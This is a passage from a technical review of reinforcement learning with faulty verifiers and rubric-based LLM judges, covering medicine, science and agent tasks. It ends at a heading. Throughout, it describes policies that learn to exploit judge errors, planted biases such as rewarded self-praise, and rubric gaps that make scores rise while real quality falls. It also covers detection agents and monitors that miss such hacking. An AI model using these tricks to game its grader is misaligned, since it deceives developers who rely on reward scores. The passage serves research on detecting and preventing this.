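The correction can't recover lost information. When every question has the same error rates, it only multiplies the centred rewards and their noise by 1/J, so the number of attempts in the illustration stays at 5,000. The effect is similar to raising the learning rate. If the correction came before GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the division would cancel it, so the published methods apply it afterwards.

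*Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) estimates one pair of error rates from a small labelled sample and assumes that J is positive and that errors depend only on whether the answer is right. Gupta and Joshi report gains of up to 6.7 points for this method with real reward models, and of 1.2 to 2.8 points for another correction with real verifiers. The second correction failed on wrong reference answers taken from the model's own mistakes, even when given the true error rate. Neither method has been tested on errors that the policy can learn to trigger, which would make any rate measured at the start outdated.

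Hybrid verifiers are a better-supported remedy for false negatives. Besides the 2.3-point gain that Huang and colleagues found, a method called TinyV gained 2.6 to 2.8 points by sending rejected answers to a 1.5-billion-parameter model for a second check, which made each step take 6% longer. Its developers did not report how often that model accepts wrong answers, so the risk added by the second check is unknown. A verifier that is more accurate on a fixed set of answers may also improve training only slightly. In its developers' tests, training with rewards from xVerify scored only 0.8 points higher than training with a rule-based verifier, although xVerify was a far more accurate classifier.

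Developers can also train a judge to resist known tricks. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled them as wrong and added them to the judge's training data. The resulting 7-billion-parameter judge accepted 0.1% of the empty responses on average and stayed as accurate as before on ordinary answers. The test responses were similar in kind to the training fragments but were not in the training data. Zhao and colleagues never used the judge to train a policy.

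In a study by Li, Wu and Liu, which Gupta and Joshi summarise, fine-tuning a judge on tokens that had fooled it prevented all eight collapses that false positives had caused in earlier runs. A new search still found tokens that the fine-tuned judge accepted 9% to 31% of the time. A different policy could find these tokens, even though the one in the study hadn't.

The most direct remedy for errors of this kind is to use a trusted verifier occasionally. Egashira and colleagues replaced the faulty verifier with the correct one at regular intervals. Once every ten steps was enough to rescue the runs that had levelled off, but the "python" run still collapsed unless the correct verifier judged every second step. The models usually kept producing the trigger, but this did no harm. When every attempt contains the trigger, the faulty verifier gives them all the same reward, so those steps don't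 update the model and all the learning comes from the steps with the correct verifier. The correct verifier in this experiment was a simple program that cost almost nothing, but using a panel of experts for half of all training steps would rarely be practical.

### Gains from random rewards

Nearly all of this evidence comes from Qwen models. Gupta and Joshi's review includes 46 studies that train a policy, and 44 of them use a Qwen model. They found no studies that train agents with faulty verifiers, though the Sokoban test with corrupted labels appeared after their search ended.

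The reliance on Qwen is a problem because these models sometimes improve when the reward contains no information. *Spurious Rewards*, a study that Gupta and Joshi discuss, found that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Random rewards have a J of zero, so they should have taught the model nothing. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse, and most of Qwen's gain disappeared on newer competition problems.

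Researchers disagree about the reason. Some propose that GRPO's limits on the size of each policy update favour whatever the model already tends to do. One such tendency in Qwen2.5-Math is reasoning in code, which works well on these problems. Others suggest that the model had already seen the test questions, and that random rewards might help it recall the answers. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, it completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. A third group found gains in some models outside the Qwen family and attributes them to the general strength of the model.

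Rewards that use no reference answers raise a similar question. In *Verifier-Free RL for LLMs via Intrinsic Gradient-Norm Reward*, Wen, Yu and colleagues (2026) rewarded Qwen2.5-7B for responses that would change its weights least if it trained on them. The model averaged 69.8% on three mathematics benchmarks, compared with 67.1% after training on correct answers. This reward isn't random and may well favour good solutions, but the result can't show how much the model learned from the reward, because MATH-500 was one of the benchmarks and both models in the study were from the Qwen2.5 family.

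A control run with random rewards and a second family of models would help separate these explanations. The two main experiments, on J and on learnable errors, each include one of these. In Rad and colleagues' run with J at zero, the model gained only 0.6 points, so random rewards did little for it on those programming problems. Egashira and colleagues generated new sums for every step, which rules out memorised answers, and saw the same collapse in OLMo as in Qwen.

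## Rubric rewards in medicine and science

Each problem in the mathematics experiments had a right answer, even when the verifier misjudged it. Open-ended medical questions rarely have a single answer that every good response must match, so developers often write a rubric for each question, have an LLM judge grade responses against it, and use the judge's verdicts as the reward. The judge can make the mistakes described in the last section, and the rubric's criteria can also be wrong or incomplete.

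### From criteria to a reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained models this way on about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions. For each question, a language model read a reference answer and wrote a separate rubric, with an average of 7.5 criteria. It labelled each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall, and these labels carried weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. (Answers earn the credit for a pitfall by avoiding it.) The reward is

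(total weight of the criteria met) / (total weight of all criteria).

GRPO then converts the rewards into advantages as usual.

One of the medical questions is how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. The reference answer calculates a full requirement of 780 milliequivalents (mEq) but recommends only about 150 at first, because correcting the acidity too quickly is risky. The table applies four of the seven criteria to four invented answers. A meets all four criteria, B gives the right dose and explains it, C calculates the full 780 mEq and recommends giving all of it, and D gives the right dose and nothing else.

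| Criterion (weight) | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula for the full requirement (1.0) | yes | no | yes | no |
| Recommends about 150 mEq (1.0) | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Explains why the first correction is only partial (0.7) | yes | yes | no | no |
| Notes that the acidosis is severe (0.3) | yes | no | yes | no |
| Reward | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| GRPO advantage | +1.64 | −0.07 | −0.59 | −0.98 |

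Every verdict in the table is correct, yet C scores higher than D despite having more than five times the recommended dose. A weighted sum lets a good calculation make up for a dangerous recommendation. FrontierCode avoids this problem in software by scoring any solution zero if it fails an essential criterion.

The rubric's seven criteria also omit potassium. Bicarbonate can lower blood potassium, so a careful answer would advise checking it. B's reward would stay at 0.57 whether it added this advice or wrongly claimed that potassium needs no attention. Even a perfect judge would give the same scores, because it can only mark the criteria it receives.

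### How much the criteria help

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with 16 answers per question and GPT-4o-mini as the judge. For comparison, they trained the same model on scores from 1 to 10 that the judge gave each answer without a rubric. The best rubric method beat this direct scoring by up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and by 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Both figures are relative gains, not percentage points.

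In the best method, the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single score from 1 to 10, so the largest gains came from showing the judge the criteria and not from taking a weighted sum of separate verdicts.

A smaller experiment, with 3,500 training questions taken from HealthBench, gives absolute scores:

| What the judge had during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Neither a rubric nor a reference answer | 23.9% |
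| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric written by people | 34.8% |

A reference answer alone and a rubric alone each added about 8 points, and a rubric based on a reference answer added 12. Gunjal and colleagues write that even their weakest rubric method clearly beat the reference answer, but the difference in this table is 0.3 points.

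The HealthBench gains should also be treated with some caution because GPT-4o-mini graded both the training answers and the final test. A model that had learned to exploit this judge's mistakes would also score higher on the test. GPQA-Diamond mostly avoids this problem because it has an answer key, and the gain there was much smaller.

### Wrong verdicts and missing criteria

An answer can earn too high a reward in two ways. In a verifier error, the judge marks a criterion wrongly, for example by crediting D with an explanation it never gave. In a specification error, the judge marks every criterion correctly, but the criteria omit something that matters, such as the potassium. A better judge can reduce verifier errors but not specification errors.

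Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues measured these separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then marked the same answers against the same criteria. On answers from the model before this training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% of both.

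Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the training judge had started crediting since the previous check. They counted a new credit as wrong only if all three panel members rejected it.

| Share of new credits that were wrong | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

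The share of wrong credits could rise even if the model wasn't making more use of the judge's errors, because once a model stops improving, few new credits can be correct and random changes in the judge's verdicts make up more of the total. But HealthBench scores also fell with the weak judge, peaking at step 200 and losing a quarter of their gain by step 450, while with the strong judge they were still rising at the end. Medical runs with 14- and 32-billion-parameter models and the weak judge showed the same increase in wrong credits.

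All 53,447 wrong credits came from three kinds of mistake. The judge accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion (36%), credited something the answer only implied (35%), or accepted a related point in place of the required one (29%). The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions were nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. The policy apparently found more ways to trigger the kinds of mistake that were there from the start, so a judge's accuracy on early answers can overstate its accuracy later, as with the exploitable errors in mathematics.

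Better-written criteria could prevent some of these mistakes. One criterion for the bicarbonate question requires the answer to use the patient's weight and three of his blood values, so a lenient judge may credit an answer that uses only the weight. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) calls a criterion atomic if it is a single yes-or-no point. If this criterion were split into four atomic ones, an answer that uses only the weight would meet just one of them.

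### Strong judges prefer the untrained model without the rubric

To look for specification errors, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel of three models compare answers from the trained and untrained models, with and without the rubric. They used the medical run with the strong judge, where verifier errors were least common. The panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when it had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when it didn't.

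Ratings on a seven-point scale suggest why. The trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 2.91 for conciseness, 1.10 for relevance and 0.85 for factual correctness. The rubrics placed 90.2% of their weight on things an answer should contain and only 8.6% on errors or content it should avoid. During training, the share of criteria the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for the first kind and fell slightly from 51.6% to 49.6% for the second. No rubric can list every false or irrelevant statement a model might add, although it is easy to list facts that belong in an answer.

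Mahmoud and colleagues didn't train on rubrics with a different balance, so they haven't shown that the imbalance caused the decline. Gunjal and colleagues did remove the pitfall criteria, and the HealthBench score was 37.2% with and without them. They suspect that language models are bad at anticipating the mistakes that matter. HealthBench may also fail to measure the damage, because its criteria put 76% of their weight on things an answer should contain. In the run with the strong judge, the HealthBench score kept rising even though the answers did worse with judges that had no rubric.

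The panel is an imperfect standard, and each setting had only one training run. But LLM judges often favour longer answers, so this bias is unlikely to explain why the panel preferred the untrained model's shorter ones.

### Planting a known bias

Ordinary judges have many biases, so it is hard to tell which one a policy is exploiting or when it began to do so. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore added biases deliberately. An ordinary judge scored each answer against its rubric, and a second judge added a bonus of 0.5 if the answer had a particular feature. Because the two scores were separate, Wang and colleagues could see when the bonus grew while the rubric score stalled or fell.

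Qwen3-4B was trained with each of four biases on each of two datasets, VerInstruct for instruction following and HealthBench for medicine. The model exploited the bias in six of the eight runs. The table gives the training step at which the score gap and the use of the feature had both become clear.

| Feature that earned the bonus | VerInstruct | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Particular words | 116 | 91 |
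| Blessing phrases | not exploited | 68 |
| Praise for its own answer | 478 | 460 |
| A particular format | 301 | not exploited |

How soon the model exploited a feature depended largely on how that feature related to good work in the first 60 steps. The three features it exploited soonest were about as common in good answers as in bad ones, so ordinary training didn't discourage them. The odds of self-praise appearing were about half as high in good answers as in bad ones, and the model took more than 450 steps to exploit it. A short trial run could therefore miss a bias that would ruin a longer run.

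Self-praise also hurt performance the most. Training without an added bias raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1. Training with the other two biases the model exploited led to scores of 43.2 and 44.4.

Outside such an experiment, a developer has no separate clean score. Wang and colleagues built an LLM agent to look for hacking in the information a developer would have: the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores from each step. The agent compares early answers with late ones, proposes a feature that might be earning undeserved credit, measures how common it is, and narrows down when it began to spread. Its best version missed the true starting point by an average of 20 steps, compared with averages of 33 to 70 for general coding agents. Monitors that read each step separately found no hacking in three of the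 six runs. All six runs contained hacking, so these figures don't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

Mahmoud and colleagues found another warning sign that doesn't need a judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how likely it was to write the same answers without seeing the rubric. This likelihood rises as the model absorbs what the criteria ask for. In all four runs, it followed the panel's scores closely and peaked within 100 steps of their peak, while the training judge's scores kept rising until about the end of the run.

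### Changing the criteria during training

A fixed rubric rewards the same shortcut at every step. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removes a random share of the criteria at each step and scores all the answers in a group on the rest. In the bicarbonate example, dropping the formula criterion lowers C's reward from 0.43 to 0.15 and raises D's from 0.33 to 0.50. Dropping the dose criterion instead raises C's reward to 0.65 and lowers D's to zero. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, dropout on average only scales the differences between the answers' rewards. It therefore doesn't correct bad weights, but makes the reward less predictable for an answer that relies on a single criterion. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not a proven explanation.

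They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on medical and science rubrics. GPT-4o-mini judged the training answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs at least 20 times as much, graded separate test questions from HealthBench-Hard and ResearchQA. For the 8B model, its scores were:

| | Best score during training | Average over steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, all criteria | 31.2% | 28.2% |
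| Medicine, about half dropped | 31.5% | 30.1% |
| Science, all criteria | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| Science, about half dropped | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. Stopping the ordinary run at its best point would have given a better model than continuing with dropout, especially in science, but a developer would need a stronger judge or another warning sign to know when to stop. Dropping similar criteria together worked better than dropping them separately, because a near-duplicate that remains can keep rewarding the same shortcut. Giving extra weight to the criteria on which a group's answers differed most made the decline worse, with a late medical average of 27.0%.

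*Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) adds criteria to the reward one at a time. The newest criterion gets half the weight, and the earlier ones share the other half. In creative writing, the researchers found that training on a single criterion kept improving answers on that criterion, but overall quality peaked after about 100 steps and then declined, so they add the next criterion at about that point. The judge is a frozen copy of the starting model that compares answers in pairs instead of scoring them one by one. An answer's reward for a criterion is the share of the other answers in its group that it beats.

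This method was tested mainly in creative writing, where three professional annotators preferred the trained Qwen3-4B's stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time. On HealthBench, it improved the score by 14.60%, compared with 8.26% for Rubrics as Rewards and 13.52% for rubrics specific to each question. The curriculum without pairwise comparison improved the score by 13.40%, so pairwise judging added little in medicine. It mattered more in creative writing, perhaps because a judge is more consistent when checking whether an answer lists side effects than when rating a plot. Motwani and colleagues also randomly dropped criteria from a fixed writing rubric, which raised the win rate on one benchmark and lowered it on another.

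### Looking for missing criteria

Neither dropout nor a curriculum can reward advice about potassium if no criterion covers it. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to find such gaps before training. In their method, RubricArmor, one model writes a bad answer that meets every criterion, another confirms that the answer has a serious defect, and a third revises the rubric. The system keeps the revision only if the bad answer now loses credit and a reviewer finds that the other valid criteria remain. In one example, the original rubric only required an answer to name Paris as the capital of France, so an answer that also placed Paris in Asia got full marks. The revised rubric also checks the location.

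RubricArmor was first tested on nine sets of answer pairs, where a good rubric should give the better answer a higher score. It ranked 77.1% of the pairs correctly on average, compared with 74.0% for the best existing method and 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one try. Accuracy was only 71.7% when the attacking model described possible defects instead of writing out the bad answers. In reinforcement learning on 2,000 general chat queries, RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons across three small Qwen models. None of this training used medical rubrics, where finding a gap may take expert knowledge. For example, if none of the models involved can identify bicarbonate's effect on potassium, a gap that depends on it will remain.

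A pairwise method can also find missing criteria by writing them after seeing the answers. In *Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a judge lists how two answers differ, then writes criteria for those differences and scores each from −2 to +2. A program computes the weighted average and adds the results of exact checks, such as a word limit, where these exist. If only one answer advises checking potassium, the judge can notice the difference and reward that answer, but if neither mentions potassium, the comparison doesn't reveal the omission.

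Jia and colleagues compare one randomly chosen answer in each group of eight with the other seven, which takes seven comparisons rather than the 28 needed to compare every pair. After reinforcement learning, their model averaged 71.3 on five general benchmarks, compared with 69.4 when the judge scored answers separately and 68.4 with a conventional reward model. More than two-thirds of the gain over the reward model came from one benchmark, JudgeMark-v2, and none of the five was medical.

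### What separate verdicts add to credit assignment

Even a rubric that produces only one total can separate answers that a right-or-wrong reward would treat alike. The four criteria in the bicarbonate example allow ten different rewards, so fewer groups end in a tie, which gives no update. But the correct formula and the dangerous dose in C still get the same advantage.

*CoCA* (2026) compares the answers in a group on each criterion separately, then assigns that criterion's credit to the parts of the text that seem most relevant to it. Suppose one answer has the right formula and the wrong dose, another has the right dose and no formula, and they are otherwise equal. Both criteria have a weight of 1.0, so their total rewards are equal and GRPO makes no update. With *CoCA*, the average verdict on the formula criterion is 0.5, so the first answer gets +0.5 and the second gets −0.5. The signs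 are reversed on the dose criterion. Training can then reinforce the formula in the first answer while discouraging its dose.

The weak point is the link between the verdict and the text. In the shopping tasks, a log recorded which click bought the shoes that failed the waterproof check, but *CoCA* has to estimate relevance from how the model's word probabilities shift when it is given a criterion. When an answer fails because it leaves something out, no passage contains the mistake. For a task with many steps, someone would also have to work out which step led to the passage or the omission.

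An LLM judge's verdict may not depend on the evidence that a criterion requires. *MetaRubric* (2026) tests for this by removing that evidence and checking whether the judge still gives credit, which it calls "vacuous credit". With a program that compares a product's attributes, a developer can read the code to see which fact decides the result. An LLM judge has to be tested by removing evidence for every kind of criterion, and may need retesting as the policy's answers change.

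## Long tasks with no outcome check: DRACO and judges of agent behaviour

A judge with a rubric can also grade an agent's whole attempt at a task, using a transcript of perhaps twenty or fifty actions and the environment's responses. If there is no test suite, answer key or target database, the judge's grade is the only evidence of success.

### A critic that can see the solution

*SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduced an earlier method for a setting partly like this one. It trained an agent to write a Python function from a vague description. The agent has up to ten rounds to ask for details from a simulated colleague, who can see a reference solution that the agent can't. Ten hidden tests then check the agent's code.

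Suppose the function calculates shipping costs, and the agent asks whether heavy orders cost more. The conversation alone doesn't show whether this was a useful question, but anyone who can see a special rule for heavy orders in the reference code knows that it was. SWEET-RL therefore trains a critic, a second model that scores each turn with the reference solution in view. The critic learns from pairs of attempts at the same task, one of which had a better final result. Its training increases

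σ(β × (sum of turn scores in the better attempt − sum of turn scores in the worse attempt)),

where σ turns any number into a probability and β is a constant. Nobody labels individual turns. The trained critic then ranks 16 possible actions at each turn, and the agent learns to prefer actions from the top half to actions from the bottom half.

An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way solved 40.4% of the programming tasks, up from 22.4%. Training on pairs of whole attempts, without a critic, reached 34.4%. Training with a critic that couldn't see the hidden reference solution reached only 31.2%, which was worse than using no critic. The expert that judged customer-service actions for VPR had a similar advantage because it could see the reference actions.

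SWEET-RL improves credit assignment where an outcome check exists, but it can't replace that check because it still depends on the hidden tests to decide which attempt in each pair was better.

### How DRACO turns a rubric into step credit

In *DRACO*, Gandhi, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained an agent without using reference solutions or task outcomes. They used AppWorld, the simulation of everyday apps, where unit tests can check every task. They used these tests only to measure the results, so they could compare their method with training on true outcomes.

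For each task, the agent makes six attempts, and a judge (GPT-5.4) does the following:

1. It writes criteria from the task instructions alone.
2. It reads each attempt and adds criteria, mainly for things that went wrong.
3. It merges these into one list and marks every attempt as passing or failing each criterion, or marks the criterion as not applicable.
4. It names the steps responsible for each verdict.

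DRACO drops any criterion that no attempt failed. One task was to follow every artist with an indie song in the user's playlists, and its criteria included identifying the indie songs correctly and using only the user's own playlists. The criteria are very specific, and 84% were written for only one of the 90 training tasks.

The reward for an attempt is

R = (criteria passed − criteria failed) / (criteria passed + criteria failed).

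GRPO turns the six rewards into advantages, and DRACO then redistributes each attempt's advantage over its steps. The quality Q of a step is the share of passes among the verdicts that cite it, and a step that no verdict cites gets the average Q of the cited steps. If the attempt's advantage is positive, each step's weight is Q, so better steps get more of the credit. If the advantage is negative, the weight is 1 − Q, so worse steps get more of the penalty. Each step's part of the total is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights.

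The total push on the attempt stays the same as in GRPO, and no step is pushed in the opposite direction from the attempt as a whole. An attempt can therefore fail the task and still be reinforced. In one logged example, an attempt failed three of its five criteria but had a positive advantage because the rest of its group did worse.

### When the judge blames the wrong step

Consider an invented attempt at another kind of AppWorld task, accepting all pending payment requests from the user's coworkers. The agent fetches only the first page of the coworker list, so it misses a request from someone on the second page. Suppose that the rubric has four criteria, and that other attempts failed the three that this one passed, so DRACO keeps them all:

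- The agent used the contact list to decide who was a coworker. (Pass, step 2)
- It retrieved all pending requests. (Pass, step 3)
- It accepted every request from a coworker and no others. (Fail)
- It checked that the payments went through. (Pass, step 5)

The real mistake was in step 2. But the missing payment first becomes visible in step 4, where the agent accepts the requests, and the judge blames that step. If the attempt has an advantage of −1 and all the steps are equally long, the credit is:

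| Step | GRPO | DRACO, judge blames step 4 | DRACO, judge blames step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Log in | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 2. Fetch the first page of coworkers | −1 | 0 | −3 |
| 3. Fetch all pending requests | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4. Accept requests from people on the list | −1 | −4 | −1 |
| 5. Check the payments and finish | −1 | 0 | 0 |

With the wrong attribution, step 4 gets four times its GRPO penalty, although its code correctly processed the list it had. The faulty step gets no penalty, so ordinary GRPO would have been better for this attempt.

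DRACO's instructions make this kind of error likely. The judge must cite at least one step for every pass or fail, even when the agent failed by leaving something out. For an omission, it may cite the last step by which the agent should have acted. One wrong citation can matter a lot, because the judge cites the median step for only one criterion. If the rubric had included a criterion about fetching every page, the judge would probably have cited step 2 for it. Such criteria recur in DRACO's rubrics.

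Gandhi and colleagues did not measure how often the judge correctly identifies the step at fault. They point out that better task scores don't establish the judge's accuracy, since training can still work when some credit is misplaced. Shuffling the citations between steps, as in VICT's control with randomized links, would show how much the accuracy of the citations matters.

### How close DRACO comes to training on true outcomes

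The main experiments used Qwen3.6-27B. The table gives average success rates on AppWorld's normal test tasks, its challenge tasks (which involve unfamiliar apps), and banking tasks from τ-bench (which were not used in training).

| Training | AppWorld, normal | AppWorld, challenge | τ-bench banking |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.4% | 49.7% | 15.8% |
| GRPO with true outcomes | 80.0% | 59.9% | 17.6% |
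| Fixed rubric, no step credit | 81.1% | 60.5% | 19.4% |
| Fixed rubric, step credit | 81.9% | 59.4% | 18.7% |
| New rubrics, no step credit | 82.1% | 59.3% | 19.7% |
| DRACO (new rubrics, step credit) | 85.3% | 61.5% | 20.4% |
| DRACO, model judges itself | 81.1% | 61.0% | 21.1% |

DRACO beat training on true outcomes by 5.3 points on the normal tasks and 1.6 on the challenge tasks. The outcome reward was all-or-nothing, so a group of six attempts produced no update when all six succeeded or all six failed. If the agent solves a task 90% of the time, this happens in 53% of groups. Rubric scores can still differ among six successful attempts, so DRACO could have done better even if its judge was no more accurate than the unit tests. Rewarding the share of unit tests passed would have been a stronger baseline.

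SALT, which uses true outcomes and assigns credit to steps by comparing them across attempts, did better than DRACO. With the older model Qwen2.5-32B, DRACO raised success on the normal tasks from 35.7% to 62.9%, while SALT's published result is 66.2%. On the challenge tasks, DRACO scored 34.0% and SALT scored 36.8%. Different teams ran the training, so the gap of about 3 points is only a rough estimate of how much success is lost without true outcomes.

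Most of DRACO's improvement didn't require its two main ideas. Scoring each attempt once on a fixed rubric, without step credit, gained 11.7 points on the normal tasks, compared with DRACO's 15.9, and 10.8 points on the challenge tasks, compared with 11.8. The rubric had 21 general criteria, such as fetching complete data and recovering from errors, which GPT-5.4 had derived from 720 attempts by the untrained model. This method also solved slightly more of the challenge tasks in all three trials than DRACO did, at 45.6% against 43.9%.

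On the normal tasks, new rubrics alone added 1.0 point to the fixed-rubric score and step credit alone added 0.8, but together they added 4.2. Gandhi and colleagues explain that step credit can only separate good steps from bad ones if the attempt passed some criteria and failed others. With fixed rubrics, the agent soon passed nearly all the criteria, and by the last quarter of training, step credit made no distinction between steps in 92% of attempts, compared with 57% with new rubrics.

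Each method seems to have had only one training run, so differences of a point or two mean little. The untrained model's score is also uncertain, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points across repeated tests. Training on random rewards gave 74.0% on the normal tasks, well below DRACO's score but above the untrained model's average.

The agent mostly became more reliable. The share of normal tasks it solved in all three trials rose from 47.6% to 72.8%, while the share it solved at least once rose by only 3.9 points. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 93.5% on the same tasks without any AppWorld training, so DRACO's results are far below what models can do there.

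### Letting the model judge itself

Using GPT-5.4 as the judge cost $1,607 over 100 training steps. Using the model being trained as its own judge cost $316. To guard against leniency, the model scored each attempt three times, and a criterion counted as passed only if it passed all three times. The resulting agent's average success rate was about as high as that of an agent trained on true outcomes, but it was less consistent on the challenge tasks, solving 36.9% of them in all three trials, compared with 40.4% for the agent trained on true outcomes.

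The precaution was sensible. Gandhi and colleagues also had the model re-mark the criteria that GPT-5.4 had marked, giving each a single score. It agreed with GPT-5.4 on 89.4% of verdicts, but a judge that passed everything would have agreed on 72.0%. The model passed 30.4% of the criteria that GPT-5.4 had failed and failed only 1.3% of those it had passed. If GPT-5.4 was always right, these rates give a J of about 0.68. The rate of wrong passes rose from 22% in the first quarter of training to 35% in the last, perhaps partly because the later criteria required finer distinctions.

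*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) also found that some inexpensive judges can train strong models on rubric-based tasks. But it did not specifically test for judge biases that a policy could learn to exploit. Such biases caused much of the damage in the medical experiments.

### Judges that approve failed attempts

Models are often lenient when they judge agents. Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025) call this tendency to approve flawed behaviour "agreement bias". In *Let's Think in Two Steps*, they tested judges on about 1,300 attempts at web and desktop tasks. The judges saw screenshots and actions, while programs with access to the true state of each environment supplied the correct verdicts.

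Their remedy is to question the judge twice. It first sees only the task and the opening screenshot, and describes what a good attempt would involve. It then judges the full attempt with this description in view. The table shows how often four of the judges recognised successes and failures, with J calculated from the two rates:

| Judge | Successes recognised | Failures recognised | J | Successes, two steps | Failures, two steps | J, two steps |
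|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Lite | 96% | 34% | 0.30 | 90% | 51% | 0.41 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 55% | 0.49 | 88% | 76% | 0.64 |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | 64% | 0.54 | 87% | 78% | 0.65 |
| GPT-5 | 86% | 78% | 0.64 | 85% | 87% | 0.72 |

These models date from 2025, and the stronger ones were less biased, so current judges may do better. But even a moderate bias has large effects when most attempts fail. On the desktop tasks, where the agent succeeded 22% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash recognised 97% of successes and 63% of failures. About 57% of the attempts it approved were therefore failures, so an agent trained on them would be learning from mostly bad examples.

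Taking the majority of eight verdicts hardly changed the share of failures recognised, which went from 47% to 48% on the web tasks and from 63% to 62% on the desktop tasks. Voting removes random errors, but it can't correct a judge that is more likely than not to approve a particular mistake.

With the two-step method, the judges also rejected more successful attempts. Some of these rejections are debatable. If the task is to buy the cheapest product of some kind, an agent might buy the first search result. The benchmark counts this as a success if the product happens to be the cheapest, but a strict judge may reject it because the agent never compared prices.

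Andrade and colleagues also had a judge send agents back to work when it classified their attempt as a failure. On the web tasks, success rose from 45% to 46% with an ordinary judge and to 54% with the two-step judge. On the desktop tasks, it rose from 22% to 24% with the ordinary judge and to 27% with the two-step judge. In a robot task with two parts, the ordinary judge lowered the rate of full completion from 24% to 16%, while the two-step judge raised it to 32%, though each figure comes from only 50 trials. The judges corrected agents during the task rather than training them, so these results don't show how well the method would work as a training reward.

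DRACO already does something similar when its judge writes criteria from the instructions before reading any attempts. This might reduce agreement bias, but Gandhi and colleagues didn't test for it.

### Finer scores, mostly for choosing among attempts

A judge that scores attempts from 1 to 5 often gives two of them the same score. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) get more information from the same judge by using the probability it assigns to each possible score. Suppose it gives one attempt a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 5, and another a 52% chance of a 4 and a 48% chance of a 5. The most likely score for both is 4, but their expected scores are 4.40 and 4.48.

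The method also uses a scale of 20 levels, repeats each evaluation and averages over separate criteria. For software agents, the criteria are whether the attempt meets the requirements, whether the output is in the right form, and whether the logs contain errors. Kwok and colleagues measured how often the judge scored a successful attempt above a failed one on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. Moving from the coarsest scale to 20 levels raised this rate from 73.1% to 77.5%, and averaging 16 evaluations instead of one raised it from 74.7% to about 77.5%. Each criterion alone gave 75–76%, and all three together gave 78.3%.

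Breaking ties also creates new mistakes. In one example with 100 repeated evaluations, the ordinary judge chose the correct attempt 12 times and tied 88 times. The finer method chose the correct attempt 77 times and the wrong one 23 times. This is still better than breaking the ordinary judge's ties by coin toss, which would give about 56 correct choices.

Most of the paper's results concern selection, where an agent makes several attempts and the verifier picks one to submit:

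| | Average attempt | Verifier's choice | Perfect choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench V2, five attempts | 83.1% | 86.5% | 92.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified, three attempts | 76.1% | 78.2% | 84.4% |

The verifier therefore achieved 38% of the possible gain on the first benchmark and 25% on the second. The Terminal-Bench percentages are consistent with a set of 89 tasks, so the verifier's gain there is about three tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, the three attempts came from different models, and always submitting the one from Claude Opus 4.5 would have scored 76.8%.

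*SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) tested the method on SWE-bench Verified with two other agents. One agent's success rate rose from 75.5% to 75.9% at 3.5 times the cost of a single attempt, and the other's rose from 72.6% to 74.3% at 4.2 times the cost. The smaller gain is well within the reported error.

Kwok and colleagues also ran two training experiments. For a robot arm, they added the verifier's estimate of progress at each step to the environment's reward. Training without this addition took about 1.8 times as many steps to reach the same success rates. For a model solving math problems, they added a score for reasoning to the usual reward for a correct answer, which made training about 1.1 times as efficient. Both rewards still included the true outcome, so the experiments show that the verifier can supplement an outcome check but not that it can replace one.

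The progress estimate would also be risky as the only reward, because an agent that is going to fail can appear to be making steady progress. On Terminal-Bench, the rank correlation between the verifier's score and the number of steps taken was 0.85 in successful attempts and 0.77 in failed ones.

### Judges that can act

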